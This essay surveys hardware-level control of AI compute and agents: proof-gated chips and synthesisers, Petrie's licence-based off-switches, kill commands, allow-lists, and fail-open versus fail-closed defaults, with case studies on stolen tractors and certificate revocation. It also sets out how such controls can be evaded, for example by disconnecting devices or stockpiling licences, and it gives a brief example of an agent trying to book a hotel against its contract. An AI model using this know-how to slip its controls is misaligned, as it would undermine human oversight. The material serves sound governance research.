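# Remote disabling of certified devices, and what happens when their authority cannot be reached

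## Proof-gated devices and the authority behind them

Remote disabling means stopping a machine from a distance, either by sending it a command or by withholding a permission it needs to run. Makers of tractors, cars, satellite terminals and household goods already build this ability into some of their products. Some AI safety researchers want to go further and have computer chips, drones and laboratory machines run only what has a checked proof of safety, with an authority able to withdraw a machine's permission to run at all. That authority might stop a dangerous system before it did harm, but it might also stop machines wrongly, and if it failed, every machine that depends on it could halt.

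*Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) sets out the most ambitious version of the idea. Tegmark is a physicist at MIT, and Omohundro runs a company called Beneficial AI Research. The paper starts from a scenario in which terrorists use an advanced AI to design a virus, hire a laboratory to make its DNA and spread it with drones. Tegmark and Omohundro would put a check at each stage. The design program would produce only designs with a proof of safety. GPUs, the chips that run most AI programs, would run only certified programs. DNA synthesisers, which build genetic material from a digital sequence, would need a proof to operate, as would drones.

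Proof-gated devices rely mainly on two components, proof-carrying code and provable contracts. Proof-carrying code is software that comes with a formal mathematical proof that running it will satisfy a stated specification. A provable contract is a rule in secure hardware that allows each action only after checking that it meets a set specification, using a proof, a digital signature or something similar. A machine under such a contract is a proof-gated device.

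### What the device checks

The scheme relies on proofs being easy to check even when they are very hard to find. Tegmark and Omohundro cite a checker for the proof language Metamath that is about 300 lines of code. An untrusted AI could therefore write both the program and its proof, as long as it played no part in writing the checker.

Computer scientists had proof-gating working on a small scale in the 1990s. *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking* (Necula and Lee, 1996) describes a way for an operating system's kernel, its most privileged part, to safely run code from untrusted sources. The kernel published a safety policy, and the code's supplier sent a program with a proof that it obeyed the policy. The kernel checked the proof once, in 1 to 3 milliseconds, then ran the program with no further checks. Necula's *Proof-Carrying Code* adds that if someone alters the program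 or the proof in transit, the check will usually fail, and if it still succeeds, the altered program is also safe.

*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) applies the method to AI agents, programs that book, pay and send documents on someone's behalf. Every operation passes through a checking program called the Airlock, which itself determines what the agent must prove. In the main example, a travel agency's agent must spend no more than 2,000 euros and book only hotels rated at least 7 out of 10. It tries to book an unrated hotel that pays the agency a commission. The statement it would have to prove is false, so no proof passes the check, and the Airlock can block the booking without any information about the commission.

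Tegmark and Omohundro argue from Gödel's completeness theorem that if a safety property has no proof, some way of violating it must exist, and a capable enough AI may find it. At best, this holds for the mathematical description of a machine, and the physical machine may differ from that description. Tegmark and Omohundro list bounding that difference, for everything from locks to DNA synthesisers, among the problems still to be solved. Ciliberto and colleagues likewise separate compliance from safety. The Airlock guarantees compliance with the contract, but protection in the world also requires an accurate description of what each tool does.

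No published design covers the whole path from power switch to action, but several can be combined on one AI chip. The path would then run roughly as follows.

1. The chip powers on and checks its firmware, the low-level code that operates it. This step, known as Secure Boot, is already common. The manufacturer signs the firmware with a private key, and the chip uses a matching public key to confirm the signature.
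2. The chip looks for permission to compute. In the design that Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, describes, thousands of small circuits across the chip each hold a usage allowance, which is zero at power-on. Each circuit generates a random number, and the chip's owner passes it to an authoriser. The authoriser returns a signed licence valid for that number only. The circuit checks the signature against a public key built into its wiring and raises the allowance.
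3. Someone submits a program with its proof. The chip checks the proof against its specification, and it can remember the result so that it need not repeat the work.
4. The program runs. In Petrie's circuits each authorised operation reduces the allowance by one, and at zero they block the part of the chip they control.

The boot check relies on the manufacturer's key and the licence check on the authoriser's key. The proof check relies on a correct specification and a working checker, and needs no key.

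### Where the authority comes in

A host can check a proof against a fixed specification without cryptography and without consulting outside parties, as Necula stressed from the start. A DNA synthesiser built this way could check every order for thirty years without a network connection. *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI* (2026) divides the work in the same way, with more modern tools. The policy stays fixed, the AI agent supplies an action with a short certificate, and the verifier checks the certificate without repeating the agent's computation.

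Necula considered signatures weaker than proofs because of their "dependency on personal authority": a trusted person can make mistakes or act in bad faith. *PCM* (2026), a protocol for messages between AI agents, uses signed records in place of logical proofs, and according to its description, such a record is only as good as its signer. But a device can verify a signature offline, just as it can verify a proof. Being cut off from the network matters only if the device needs something *new* from outside, which can happen in three ways.

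Revocation is the withdrawal of a permission before it expires. A valid proof stays valid even if the specification turns out to have missed a danger or the machine is stolen, and a stolen chip checks proofs as well as it did for its owner. Information about either problem therefore has to come from outside the device.

Permission can also be made to expire. Tegmark and Omohundro suggest short-lived digital tokens, whose issuer could shut down every AI system that depends on them by no longer issuing new ones.

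The last is a change in the rules. Suppose the synthesiser's specification forbids any sequence on a list of known pathogens. When biologists identify a new pathogen, every machine with the old list will still accept orders for it that come with valid proofs. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) considers this problem for AI chips. An operator who dislikes the new rules can decline to install them, so the paper would require each chip to obtain a periodic licence that names a minimum version of the rules. A chip with an older version would stop working. The licence need not come over the internet, but somebody has to deliver it.

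There are two reasons to accept this dependence. The first is that some questions cannot be settled by a proof. *Resourced Authority* (2026), a model for governing AI agents, separates a fast loop on the chip, which enforces a signed licence with no network contact, from a slow loop of people and institutions who judge whether harm has occurred and decide whether to sign the next licence. Whoever holds the signing key holds the authority. The second reason is that people make mistakes when they write rules. Petrie and Aarne discuss giving chips a minimal set of rules that nobody could ever revoke. This would protect a device from a distant authority's errors, but they point out that if that version had a security flaw, nobody could repair it without the users' cooperation.

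Most of the hardware proposals accept that devices will depend on an authority. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026), for instance, proposes that AI hardware regularly report its compliance to a licensing or oversight authority, but acknowledges that some installations have no permanent connection.

### Who holds which power

The authority behind a proof-gated device is made up of at least four parties, which can fail separately.

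The authority decides which devices or programs may run and can withdraw that permission. The licence service is the computers and staff that issue permissions day to day, and it may belong to someone else. The owner bought the device, and the user works with it. For a DNA synthesiser, these four might be a health regulator, a software firm it contracts, a university and a doctoral student. Tegmark and Omohundro sketch a similar chain for AI chips, in which a regulator issues tokens to an approved project, which distributes them across its machines. Someone else may write the specification. Omohundro, in *Regulating AGI*, suggests that organisations like NIST, the US standards institute, could write provable contracts for many others to use.

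The split matters because, if the software firm goes bankrupt, the synthesiser may stop even though the regulator wants it to run and the university has followed every rule. Pure proof checking depends less on a particular operator. Ciliberto and colleagues let anyone host the Airlock, because the parties verify which software is running, regardless of who runs it. A licence service is harder to replace because a new operator needs the signing key.

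The service may also have to issue many licences. To estimate how often his random numbers might repeat, Petrie assumes a million chips with a thousand circuits each, and two licences a day for every circuit. That comes to two billion licences a day, or about 23,000 a second.

Designers have to decide what a device does when those licences stop arriving. A device that fails open keeps working when it cannot reach the authority, while one that fails closed stops. For example, an electric lock that fails open suits an office stairway, because it needs current to stay shut and so lets people out if a fire cuts the power. A pharmacy's drug store has a lock that needs current to open, so the drugs stay locked up in a power cut. Petrie's chip is designed to fail closed, turning off when licences stop arriving, because no one can reliably send an "off" signal to a shielded chip in an unknown place.

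Giving anyone this power creates two risks. The first is that the authority, or someone who has gained control of it, deliberately stops machines that should be running. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, warns that established AI firms could use such controls to their own advantage, that authoritarian governments could abuse them, and that many states will reject a remote switch that another country controls. Outsiders might also cause a stoppage, for example by triggering a device's defences against tampering.

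The second is accidental mass stoppage, in which a server failure or a lost key stops the whole certified fleet at once. A certified fleet is all devices of a kind that operate under one authority's approval. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (Ma, Forzani and colleagues, 2026) describes full-chip shutdown as a single point of failure that would also halt harmless work on the same chip. Failing open would reduce this risk, but it would also let a thief defeat revocation by unplugging the network cable.

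### What exists today

In April 2026, Ansari, a computer scientist at the University of Chester, reviewed 20 proposed ways of governing AI hardware and rated each for readiness on a four-point scale. "Currently deployable" means that working prototypes or products exist. "Near-term" means that a mechanism needs engineering but no basic research. "Requires R&D" means that it is plausible but has no working prototype. "Speculative" means that there is no clear way to build it. Seven of the 20 concern enforcement.

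| Enforcement mechanism | Ansari's rating |
|---|---|
| Cloud companies denying access to customers | Currently deployable |
| Export controls on chips | Currently deployable |
| Controls on chipmaking equipment and factories | Currently deployable for monitoring and equipment restrictions; near-term for a comprehensive system |
| Licensing of large computations | Currently deployable as a reporting duty; requires R&D if hardware enforces it |
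| Limits on connections between chips | Near-term outside the chip; speculative on the chip |
| Off-switches built into chips | Requires R&D |
| Remote slowing or disabling of chips | Requires R&D technically; speculative politically |

The mechanisms Ansari rates highest all work through companies, customs officers and paperwork, while those that would make a chip itself stop are further off. According to Ansari, nobody has fabricated Petrie's off-switch or the separate guarantee processor that Petrie and Aarne propose, or tested either against physical attack. He cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop such mechanisms, which would then take another four years to spread widely. His ratings are one researcher's reading of public documents, and he notes that secret or proprietary work may be further along. Ma and colleagues, writing three months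 later, also describe hardware enforcement as mostly policy proposals. Their alternative, which slows a chip down gradually, has so far run only in a simulator.

Some of the parts are ordinary commercial technology. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) points to Intel On Demand as well as Secure Boot. Intel On Demand sells customers licences to unlock functions of a chip they already have. These products lack protection against a determined owner who physically tampers with the chip, and no public authority has the power to stop a whole fleet of them.

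So no one has observed a fleet of proof-gated devices lose contact with its authority, or an authority misuse such a fleet. The available evidence comes from machines that don't check proofs but do depend on a remote party's permission, such as tractors, cars, satellite terminals and consumer products.

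## Three ways to switch a device off remotely

An authority has three main ways to stop a distant machine. It can send a kill command, which tells the device to stop. It can keep an allow-list of devices that may operate and refuse all others. Or it can issue licences, which are signed permissions to run for a set time or a set amount of work, and then decline to renew them. Any of these works over a good connection. Without one, a device that misses a kill command keeps running, but a device that doesn't receive its next licence eventually stops.

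### Kill commands

A kill command has to identify its target and carry proof that the sender is authorized, usually a digital signature or a secret code. The machine receives the command through a modem or satellite receiver, checks the proof, and disables something it cannot work without, such as the engine's starter. It also has to store its locked state in memory that survives a loss of power, or a thief could clear the lock by disconnecting the battery.

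The best-known case comes from the war in Ukraine. CNN reported it on 1 May 2022, and CTV News ran the article as *Russians plunder US$5M farm vehicles from Ukraine*. Russian forces had occupied the southeastern city of Melitopol since early March, and over several weeks soldiers emptied a John Deere dealership there called Agrotek. They first took two combine harvesters, a tractor and a seeder, and eventually took 27 machines worth nearly $5 million. The combines cost $300,000 each. Rival groups of soldiers were involved, and one of the flatbed trucks had a white "Z", the mark of the Russian invasion force, painted on it.

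Some of the machines went only as far as a nearby village, but others travelled more than 700 miles to Chechnya, in southern Russia, where their GPS last located them in the village of Zakhan Yurt. The thieves could not start the harvesters because someone had locked them remotely. At the time of the report, the equipment was sitting on a farm near Grozny, the Chechen capital.

Nearly all of this comes from one Ukrainian businessman, whom CNN did not name for his safety, and most later articles repeat CNN. DW's *How farm vehicles stolen by Russia were remotely disabled* (2022) offers some separate support. The dealer had posted about the thefts on Facebook several times over the previous two months, and Väderstad, a Swedish manufacturer whose equipment was also stolen, commented on the posts that the machines had been locked remotely. So at least some of the machines probably were locked,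 but it is less clear how many of the 27, since CNN's contact described a failed start only for the harvesters that reached Chechnya.

Reports also disagree about who sent the command. Farm Equipment (2022), a trade magazine, credits the dealership. Entrepreneur's *John Deere Remotely Disables Tractors Stolen in Ukraine by Russian Troops* credits the manufacturer. iVT International, which covers off-road vehicles, credits "the Ukrainians". The Drive (2022), a motoring site, noted that none of the reports it had seen named anyone and that John Deere had not answered its questions. iVT International adds that the haul included combines made by Claas, a competitor. If machines from three manufacturers were all locked, John Deere could hardly have locked them all alone.

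Who acted matters because a dealer who can lock the stock in its own yard has far less power than a manufacturer who can lock every machine it has sold. The published accounts don't settle this, and they contain little detail about the order to lock. *Remote bricking of Ukrainian tractors raises agriculture security concerns* (2022) traces the lock to VIN-locking, named after the vehicle identification number, in which only authorised technicians have the codes to work on a machine's internal network. That helps explain why a thief would struggle to undo a lock, but not how that order reached the harvesters or when it was sent.

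It is also unclear whether the lock held. CNN's contact believed that the thieves had found consultants in Russia who were trying to bypass it, and noted that the thieves could still sell the harvesters for parts. DW cites experts who thought the software could be hacked, and some American farmers were already using pirated Ukrainian versions of John Deere's software to get around its repair restrictions. By the end of May nobody had reported whether the consultants succeeded, and no later account seems to settle it. The command evidently kept some expensive machines out of use for a while, but there is no evidence that it did so permanently.

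A channel that can stop stolen machines can also stop machines in legitimate use. The writer Cory Doctorow argues that John Deere's security is so poor that even moderately skilled hackers might be able to use the tool that locked the harvesters. John Fulton, an agricultural engineer at Ohio State University, is less worried. He thinks attackers would have to break into a large manufacturer and then still attack farm by farm. Who is right depends on how the manufacturers' systems are built, which outsiders cannot easily check. If one server can address every tractor, whoever controls it does not need to attack farm by farm. *Remote bricking of Ukrainian tractors raises agriculture security concerns* mentions a researcher who reached the data of 25 Teslas at once through a bug in an open-source logging tool, though access to a car's data is very different from the ability to stop it.

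Whoever locked the harvesters was also lucky that the thieves seem to have left the machines' communications working. GPS positions were still getting back from Chechnya, and a command could probably travel over the same link. Suppose instead that someone steals a DNA synthesiser from a university at noon and unplugs it from the network at one o'clock. A kill command will lock the synthesiser only if it arrives before one. If it is sent later, the sender gets no confirmation and cannot tell whether the machine is locked, switched off or still making DNA. Sending the command again helps only if the thief reconnects the machine.

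This weakness does benefit honest users. If the authority's computers fail, no commands go out and every machine keeps working. Machines that depend only on kill commands therefore fail open, and large numbers of them would stop only if someone sent the command, by mistake or on purpose.

### Allow-lists

An allow-list lets a machine run only if the authority has entered it on the list, whereas kill commands let every machine run unless the authority singles it out. The device sends an identifier, such as a serial number, to a gatekeeper, which checks the list and grants or refuses access. To stop a stolen machine, the authority deletes its entry, and the machine loses access at the gatekeeper's next check. The authority doesn't need to locate the machine or get a message through to it. It can also refuse machines it doesn't know exist, which is useful against smuggled or unregistered equipment.

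The drawback of an allow-list is that it also stops machines left off it by mistake. A new device that nobody has registered yet is refused just like a stolen one, and so is a device whose owner mistyped its serial number. An allow-list published in error can affect more machines than a mistaken kill command, because it can stop every machine it leaves out rather than the one machine a command names.

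The effect of blocking the messages depends on where the list is kept. If it is kept on a network that the device needs anyway, as with the allow-list for Starlink satellite terminals in Ukraine, a thief gains nothing by cutting the connection, because the terminal is useless without the network. The stolen synthesiser, however, can make DNA without a network, so denying it network access does not stop it unless its firmware requires a reply before each job.

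The designers could instead store a copy of the list on the synthesiser. But a thief who blocks updates would keep the old copy, which still includes the machine. The stored list would therefore need an expiry date, after which the synthesiser would stop until it received a new list. A list that expires is effectively a licence that covers many devices at once.

For AI chips, a regulator would probably combine the two methods, keeping the list itself and enforcing it by issuing or withholding licences. Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design*, describes how owners could collect their chips' identification numbers and send them to a regulator, by email if necessary. The regulator would check that the owner was entitled to use the chips and then sign licences for them. If an inspection found chips missing, the regulator would stop issuing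 licences for their numbers. This relies on each chip having a unique number that is very hard to alter, because otherwise many chips could share one entry on the list.

A regulator could also make a chip's place on the list depend on where it is. O'Gara and colleagues describe servers at known locations that send a chip a challenge and time its signed reply. Signals take time to travel, so a fast reply shows that the chip is close to the server. A slow reply may mean that the chip is far away or only that the network is congested. They suggest that regulators could treat a chip as being in a forbidden location whenever the measurements fail to rule that out. This rule is hard to evade, but it would penalize some honest owners, particularly those with poor connections near the border of a restricted country. O'Gara and colleagues list the rate of such false alarms among the questions that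 still need research.

### Licences that run out

A stop signal may never reach a stolen chip that is shielded and offline, so Petrie's 2025 off-switch includes what he calls a "deadman's switch", after the control that stops a train if the driver lets go of it. The chip works only if it has recently received permission, so the authority can stop it by sending no more permissions.

Theft is one reason to want this, but Petrie also considers a broader emergency, in which a leading laboratory discovers that a common way of developing AI produces systems that seek power and can make biological weapons. The authority might then want to halt chips whose owners had broken no rules and whose locations it had never needed to know.

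In his design, each of the chip's thousands of small circuits, which he calls security blocks, separately exchanges a random number for a signed licence. A block makes its 128-bit random number with a loop of logic gates whose timing is slightly irregular. A controller on the chip gathers the numbers from all the blocks, about 10 kilobytes in total. The owner forwards them to the authoriser and passes the licences back to the chip. This route does not need to be secure, because each block checks its own licence before adding a fixed amount to its allowance. The block counts the allowance down as it works, and at zero it stops the piece of logic it controls.

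That piece of logic can be very simple as long as the chip needs it. Petrie's smallest example is a switch that sends a packet of data left if the first digit of its address is 0 and right if it is 1. When the switch stops, data no longer reaches its destination and the whole computation goes wrong.

The random number prevents the owner from using a licence twice. A recording of yesterday's licence won't work today because the block has since generated a new number. This works only if numbers almost never repeat. At the two billion licences a day that Petrie assumes, five years would require about 3.65 trillion numbers (Petrie gives 36 trillion, apparently an arithmetic slip). There are 2<sup>128</sup> possible numbers, so the chance that a new one matches any earlier one is about 1 in 10<sup>26</sup>.

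The circuits would be small. The part that checks signatures takes up most of each block, and Petrie cites a published design for it with fewer than 9,000 logic gates. At four transistors per gate, that is about 36,000 transistors, and he allows just under 40,000 for the complete block. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, has 80 billion transistors. Ten thousand blocks would need 400 million, or 0.5% of that total. Petrie therefore estimates that they would occupy 0.5% of the die (the piece of silicon), based on transistor counts rather than measurements of a finished layout. He acknowledges that fitting thousands of blocks among the chip's other circuits could complicate its physical design.

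The effect of all these blocks on reliability is less clear. To run a chip without permission, someone would have to get past most of them without damaging the logic around them, which is hard. But each block can also stop something essential. Random manufacturing faults are probably a minor concern because the blocks add so few transistors. A design flaw would be more serious because it could appear in every chip of that model. Petrie accepts that flaws could block legitimate use and expects chipmakers to catch them with the methods they already use for other components. He also recommends mixing several kinds of block on each chip so that no single weakness would unlock it, though this means more designs have to work before an honest owner can use the chip.

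If either the outgoing random numbers or the incoming licences are blocked, the allowance runs down and the chip stops. The revocation delay, the time between the decision to stop a device and the moment it stops, therefore cannot be longer than the remaining allowance lasts. A kill command sets no such limit, because a shielded machine may never receive it. An authority could use both methods, sending a command that stops reachable machines within seconds and letting the licences of the others run out.

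However, the allowance is measured in operations, not hours. A licence that covers one day at full speed would last about ten days on a chip running at a tenth of that speed, and an idle chip could keep its allowance for as long as the power stayed on. An authority that wanted a firm deadline would also need to measure time.

Power cuts have the opposite effect. The allowance returns to zero whenever the chip is switched on, so a restarted chip needs new licences for all its blocks before it can do anything. If a data centre briefly loses electricity while the licence service is down, its chips cannot start again until the service recovers, even if they had several days of permission left.

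Every chip therefore needs the licence service to keep working, but not the computer that sends kill commands. If the service fails for longer than the allowance lasts, honest owners' chips stop working along with stolen ones. Petrie's main protection against this is to make licences last for days, which has drawbacks that the next section discusses.

### An earlier version in firmware

Petrie's 2024 design would run in the firmware of existing chips, so manufacturers could add it through an update instead of waiting for new hardware. The chip would need to verify its firmware, prevent anyone from reinstalling an older version, and have some memory that an owner cannot easily alter. Nvidia's documentation suggests that the H100 meets these requirements. Petrie estimated that a proof of concept would take three months and a sturdier version six.

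Here a licence is a small signed file that lists the chip it is for, a licence number, and how many clock cycles it allows. A clock cycle is one tick of the signal that keeps a chip's circuits in step. Petrie's sample licence allows 10<sup>15</sup> cycles, which a chip running at two billion cycles a second would use up in a little under six days.

When the chip starts up, or when its previous licence is exhausted, it searches its memory for a new licence. It checks that the licence names the right chip, has a higher number than any the chip has used before, grants a sensible allowance, and carries a genuine signature from the regulator. If so, the chip records the number as used and starts counting down the allowance. If it finds no valid licence, it displays an error message, requests one, and does no computation until one arrives.

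| | 2024 firmware design | 2025 off-switch |
|---|---|---|
| Where the check happens | In firmware that controls the whole chip | In thousands of separate circuits |
| What prevents reuse of a licence | A rising licence number | A new random number each time |
| What the chip counts | Clock cycles | Permitted operations |
| What happens after a restart | The chip runs if it has an unused licence in memory | The chip needs new licences from the authoriser |
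| Which chips could have it | New chips and possibly some already sold | New chips only |

The important difference during an outage is what happens after a restart. The older design lets an owner keep several licences in reserve. A power cut erases the rest of the licence in use, but the chip can load the next one without contacting anybody. A data centre with ten of Petrie's sample licences for each chip could keep working through an outage of nearly two months.

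An owner who has lost the regulator's approval could do the same. Petrie's licences have no expiry date, so a stock of them would keep chips running long after the regulator stopped signing new ones. He suggests that regulators could demand proof that old licences have been used before issuing more, and limit the number per chip so that they can still halt the chips in an emergency. This gives the regulator some control over the revocation delay, but a smaller reserve also shortens the outage that an honest data centre can survive, because the chip cannot distinguish an outage from a refusal to issue licences.

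The memory that records used licences also limits how often a chip can accept a new one. One secure option is to burn a tiny fuse on the chip for each licence, which nobody can reverse. Petrie thinks that a chip may have only tens or hundreds of fuses to spare. With a hundred, a chip meant to last five years could accept a new licence only about once every 18 days, which is too slow for a regulator who wants to be able to stop chips within a day. In the 2025 paper, Petrie describes a variant of the security block with 2,000 fuses, enough for daily licences over five years.

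He leaves open who the regulator would be, but he argues that chipmakers should not decide who gets licences. They have a conflict of interest, since turning customers down would be bad publicity. They could still use their existing servers to deliver licences that the regulator had signed. The regulator would remain the authority, so a fault in those servers could delay licences but not create them.

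### Slowing a chip down instead of stopping it

Both of Petrie's designs build on offline licensing, which Kulp and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, proposed in January 2024. It is called "offline" because the chip can check a licence without a live connection. O'Gara and colleagues, who include Kulp, divide the scheme into a licence that sets a limit, a meter that measures use, and a throttling action that takes effect when the licence runs out. Petrie chose a complete halt as the throttling action, but the RAND scheme also allows a chip without a licence to keep working at reduced capacity.

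Slowing an unlicensed chip instead of shutting it off would make a lost connection less damaging. The chip could finish saving its work, or keep a small but important program running while its owner waited for a new licence. How useful slowed chips would be to a thief depends on how much they slow down and how many the thief has. If unlicensed chips kept 1% of their normal performance, one would be of little use, but 10,000 would still be useful, with the combined computing power of about 100 licensed chips.

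The choice of meter also determines what the chip loses when its licence runs out. Petrie prefers to count clock cycles because they rise with almost any kind of use, and a limit on them affects all work equally. Training a large AI model requires many chips to exchange data constantly, so a more selective meter could count the data passing between chips, and throttling could restrict only those connections. A hospital running a small program on a single chip might then not notice that its licence had run out, while a company training a new model on thousands of chips would have to stop.

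Selective meters are harder to get right because someone has to predict which resource dangerous work will need. O'Gara and colleagues suggest measuring several resources at once, which would also make tampering easier to detect if the readings disagreed. In Petrie's 2024 design, a chip with inconsistent readings would have to take drastic action, such as discarding the rest of its licence, even if the owner was honest and the meter was faulty.

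## What a device should do when the authority does not answer

When licences stop arriving, a device cannot detect whether a thief has disconnected it or the authority's servers have failed. Its designers therefore have to choose one response for both cases before they sell it.

A simple calculation helps in choosing whether a device that has lost contact should keep running (fail open) or stop (fail closed). Let q be the chance that the authority would want to stop the device. Let H be the harm per day if a device it would want to stop keeps running, and C the loss per day if a good device stops. For each day out of contact, failing open causes qH of harm on average, while failing closed causes (1 − q)C of lost use. Failing closed is better when qH exceeds (1 − q)C, which is when q is greater than C/(C + H).

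In an invented example, a household whose internet-connected washing machine stops might spend $10 a day at a launderette. If a stolen machine keeps running, the extra harm, H, is perhaps $1 a day, because the theft has already happened. Failing closed is then better only if q exceeds 10/11, or about 91%. Most washing machines that lose contact have bad Wi-Fi, so they should fail open. A dangerous fault would change the figures. If each machine of one model had a 1 in 10,000 chance per day of starting a fire that cost $300,000, H would be $30, and the authority would want to stop every machine of that model. But the designers would have chosen the default years before anyone discovered the fault.

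An idle DNA synthesiser might cost a university $5,000 a day in lost work. Suppose that a synthesiser in the wrong hands has a one in 1,000 chance each day of producing a pathogen that does $100 billion of damage. H is then $100 million a day, and failing closed is better if even one in 20,000 of the machines that lose contact is in the wrong hands. Nobody knows the real daily chance, and the answer depends heavily on it. If it were one in a million, H would be $100,000 a day and the threshold would rise to about one in 21.

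### Who cuts the link

The value of q depends on why devices lose contact. Suppose one synthesiser in 10,000 is stolen, thieves always keep their machines offline, and honest machines are offline 1% of the time. In a fleet of a million, 100 stolen machines and about 10,000 honest ones are offline at any moment, so q is about 1%. That is far above the threshold of one in 20,000, so the synthesisers should fail closed. Better networks would strengthen the case for failing closed. If honest machines were offline only 0.01% of the time, about 100 of them would be offline at any moment, along with the 100 stolen ones, and q would be about 50%.

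An outage at the licence service has the opposite effect. All million machines lose contact together, and q drops to one in 10,000. C probably rises, because a university whose synthesiser stops can normally borrow a neighbour's or order DNA from a company, but neither helps when every synthesiser has stopped. If this made each idle machine five times as costly, the threshold would rise to about one in 4,000, and failing open would be better. So on these figures a synthesiser should stop when it alone loses contact and keep running when the whole fleet does, but it cannot tell which has happened.

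The choice of default also affects who cuts connections. If synthesisers fail open, anyone who gains from running one without permission will disconnect it, so more of the machines out of contact will be dangerous, which favours failing closed. If synthesisers fail closed, anyone who gains from stopping them, such as a competitor, an extortionist or a hostile state, will disconnect honest owners. More of the machines out of contact will then be harmless, which favours failing open. Designers therefore cannot assume that q measured under one default will stay the same under the other.

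A thief only has to disconnect the stolen machine, and no improvement to the authority's servers will prevent that. A saboteur has to cut off many machines in other people's buildings or take down the licence service they share. Spare servers and extra network routes make that harder, but a successful attack can stop the whole fleet.

Two recent designs for controlling AI agents both fail closed. *Sovereign Execution Broker* (He and Yu, 2026) describes a program that holds the credentials for changing a company's cloud systems, so that the agents never have them. Before it makes a change for an agent, the broker confirms that nobody has revoked the agent's permission. He and Yu's list of threats includes an agent that acts while a network fault keeps the broker from reaching the revocation service. The broker blocks changes during such a fault, because an agent could otherwise open a firewall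 port after an emergency revocation. Staff who need to act in an emergency use a separate, audited route.

Sharma (2026), in *Ethical Hyper-Velocity (EHV)*, makes the same choice for agents that recommend drug doses to hospitals. Sharma bases it on the CAP theorem, under which a system spread over a network must give up either consistency, meaning that all its parts work from the same information, or availability when the network splits. Sharma gives up availability, so an agent halts if it is cut off for longer than its current rules remain valid, which is 60 seconds in the hospital example. Sharma calls halting "strictly preferable" to working from outdated rules.

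That view rests on assumptions about H and C. Sharma calculates that 5,000 agents, each making 100 recommendations an hour, would make 168 million recommendations under outdated rules if a new policy took two weeks to reach them. By the same figures, halting the agents would withhold 500,000 recommendations an hour, and anyone who could disrupt the network for more than a minute could halt them. Whether halting is better depends on how well the hospitals' doctors can manage without the agents.

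### Browsers that ignored a missing answer

Web browsers used a fail-open check for years. A website proves its identity with a certificate, a signed file that ties the site's name to a cryptographic key. A certificate authority issues the certificate for a fixed period but can revoke it early if someone steals the site's private key. A browser can check whether a certificate has been revoked through the Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP). When no answer came, most browsers accepted the certificate anyway. Browser engineers call this "soft-fail", and they call rejecting the certificate "hard-fail".

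Adam Langley, who worked on Google's Chrome browser, explained the problem with failing open in *Revocation checking and Chrome's CRL* (2012), a post on his blog ImperialViolet. Browsers had good reasons to fail open. Hotel Wi-Fi networks, for example, often show a login page that needs a certificate while blocking the OCSP server that could confirm it. But to use a stolen key, an attacker generally has to intercept the traffic between the browser and the website, and can then usually block the OCSP request too. Langley compared the check to "a seat-belt that snaps when you crash" because it works 99% of the time, but only when nobody needs it.

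A successful check also took a median of about 300 milliseconds and an average of nearly a second, and it let the certificate authority see which sites a person visited. Langley announced that Chrome planned to drop the checks and instead send browsers a list of important revocations through its update system. An attacker could still block the updates, but would have to do so continuously from the moment of revocation, whereas an online check needs to be blocked only during the attack. The list had to stay small, so it left out most revoked certificates.

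Langley returned to the subject after the Heartbleed bug, which may have exposed the private keys of many web servers. In *No, don't enable revocation checking* (2014), he warned that if browsers failed closed, attackers could take many websites offline by flooding a single OCSP service with traffic. He doubted that certificate authorities could afford the defences. Nick Sullivan of the internet company Cloudflare similarly wrote in *High-reliability OCSP stapling and why it matters* that if browsers failed closed, "an OCSP outage would be an Internet outage".

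Such outages were common. For *Is the Web Ready for OCSP Must-Staple?* (2018), Chung, Lok and colleagues monitored OCSP servers from several parts of the world for four months. APNIC's summary, *Is the web ready for OCSP Must-Staple?* (2019), reports that 36.8% of the servers had at least one outage. Some servers that looked separate failed together. When the servers of Comodo, a large certificate authority, stopped answering requests from three of the test locations for two hours, 14 others failed at the same time. Eight of these had addresses that pointed to Comodo's server, and six shared its IP address, according to APNIC's *Incorporating OCSP Must-Staple into certificates* (2019). A certified fleet with several apparently independent licence services could have the same weakness.

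The fail-open default probably helped keep the servers unreliable. Sullivan reports that some certificate authorities had outages lasting several days without any effect on the websites that used their certificates. Another authority did not know that some of its servers had failed, and about one request in six returned an error. Browsers ignored the errors, so users had no reason to complain. A fleet that fails open could end up with a similarly neglected licence service, which would make it hard for its authority to switch to failing closed.

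Langley did think that a fail-open check was useful for software. Someone who emails a victim a malicious program usually doesn't control the victim's network, so the check will probably go through and block the program. On a certified device, a fail-open check can likewise protect an honest owner from someone else's malicious program, because the owner wants the check to work. It does little to protect the public from a thief or a dishonest owner, who can disconnect the device. Safeguards on chips and synthesisers capable of mass harm need to work against dishonest owners above all.

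According to *Managed TLS Under Migration* (2025), most browsers still connect when an OCSP server is unreachable.

### Apple's server that answered too slowly

Apple runs this kind of software check on Macs. When a user opens an app, macOS can check with Apple's OCSP server whether the developer's certificate is still valid. Apple can revoke the certificate of a developer who ships malware, and the app then won't open, according to EFF, an American digital-rights group. Earlier versions of macOS seem to have used a stored list of revoked certificates. The Eclectic Light Company's *Last Week on My Mac* (2020) estimates that a revocation could take two weeks or more to reach every active Mac this way, while the online check cut the delay to minutes.

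On 12 November 2020, the day Apple released a new version of macOS, its OCSP server stopped responding properly for several hours. Many users found that apps from other developers opened slowly or not at all. Macs without an internet connection were unaffected. Daring Fireball (2020), a blog about Apple, pointed out that Apple had designed the check to let apps open when there was no network, but apparently not when a Mac could reach the server and got no response. The developer Jeff Johnson found that blocking the connection to the server fixed the problem, according to *Apple Server Outage Makes Mac Apps Hang on Launch* (2020). An attacker could also block the connection to avoid the check.

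A device that fails open therefore needs a time limit after which it treats a slow answer as no answer. This limit is hard to set. In Langley's figures, the average check took about three times as long as the median, which suggests that a minority took several seconds. A one-second limit would skip many of those checks, but a 30-second limit would still make a Mac very tiresome to use during an outage like Apple's. To reduce the waiting, the computer could remember for a few minutes that the server was not responding, so that the user waited once and not for every app.

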